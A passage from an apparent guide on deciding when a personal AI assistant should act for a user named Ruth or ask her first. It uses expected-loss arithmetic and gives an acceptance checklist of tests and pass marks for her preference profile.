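The assistant would be right 87% of the time, but over 90% of the expected loss would come from five decisions. Eliminating every error about groceries, routes and appointments would raise its accuracy to 94.5% and save Ruth only $30.

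The assistant should ask her whenever the expected loss from acting alone is greater than the value of thirty seconds of her time, about 36 cents. A routine decision has an expected loss of 10% × $2 = 20 cents, so the assistant can go ahead. The expected loss is $20 for a decision of the second kind and $2,000 for one of the third, so it should ask about both. That means 50 questions a year, most of them short.

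Testing can't make the assistant safe to rely on for the rarest decisions. Even if it makes no mistakes in 60 tests, its true error rate could be as high as 5%, and Ruth will never face 60 real decisions about surgery.

### An acceptance checklist

*Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) recommends matching tests to the intended use, predicting what people do as well as what they say, and gathering evidence for the groups a decision affects. An assistant that acts for one person needs these checks and a few more. The pass marks below are starting points, and a developer should raise them where mistakes would do more harm.

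| Check | Pass mark | If the profile fails |
|---|---|---|
| Predict answers in a domain left out of the profile | Beats the most common answer by more than chance would explain | Use the profile only in domains it covers |
| Swap in 19 similar people's profiles | Ruth's own profile predicts her answers best | Collect more answers that distinguish her from them |
| Repeat some questions on another day | Closes at least half the gap between the baseline and her retest agreement | Ask more questions, or look for missing attributes |
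| Look at questions on which Ruth disagrees with most people | Gets at least half of the yes-or-no answers right | Record these answers as exceptions |
| Predict real choices, such as bookings and donations | Beats the most common choice | Suggest options, but let Ruth choose |
| Compare confidence with results | Predictions made with 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time | Lower the confidence before deciding when to ask |
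| Test the method on other people like Ruth | No less accurate for them than for others | Rely more on her own answers |
| Weight errors by their cost | Expected loss is below the cost of asking | Ask before making that kind of decision |
| Test her firm limits | No violations | Enforce the limits as separate rules |

The assistant should apply the checklist separately to each kind of decision, because a profile may be good enough for booking trains but useless for choosing a charity. Even if the profile passes every check, the assistant should ask Ruth before doing anything she can't undo. It should also repeat the tests when her circumstances change or when the developer replaces the underlying language model, since a new model may interpret the same profile differently.
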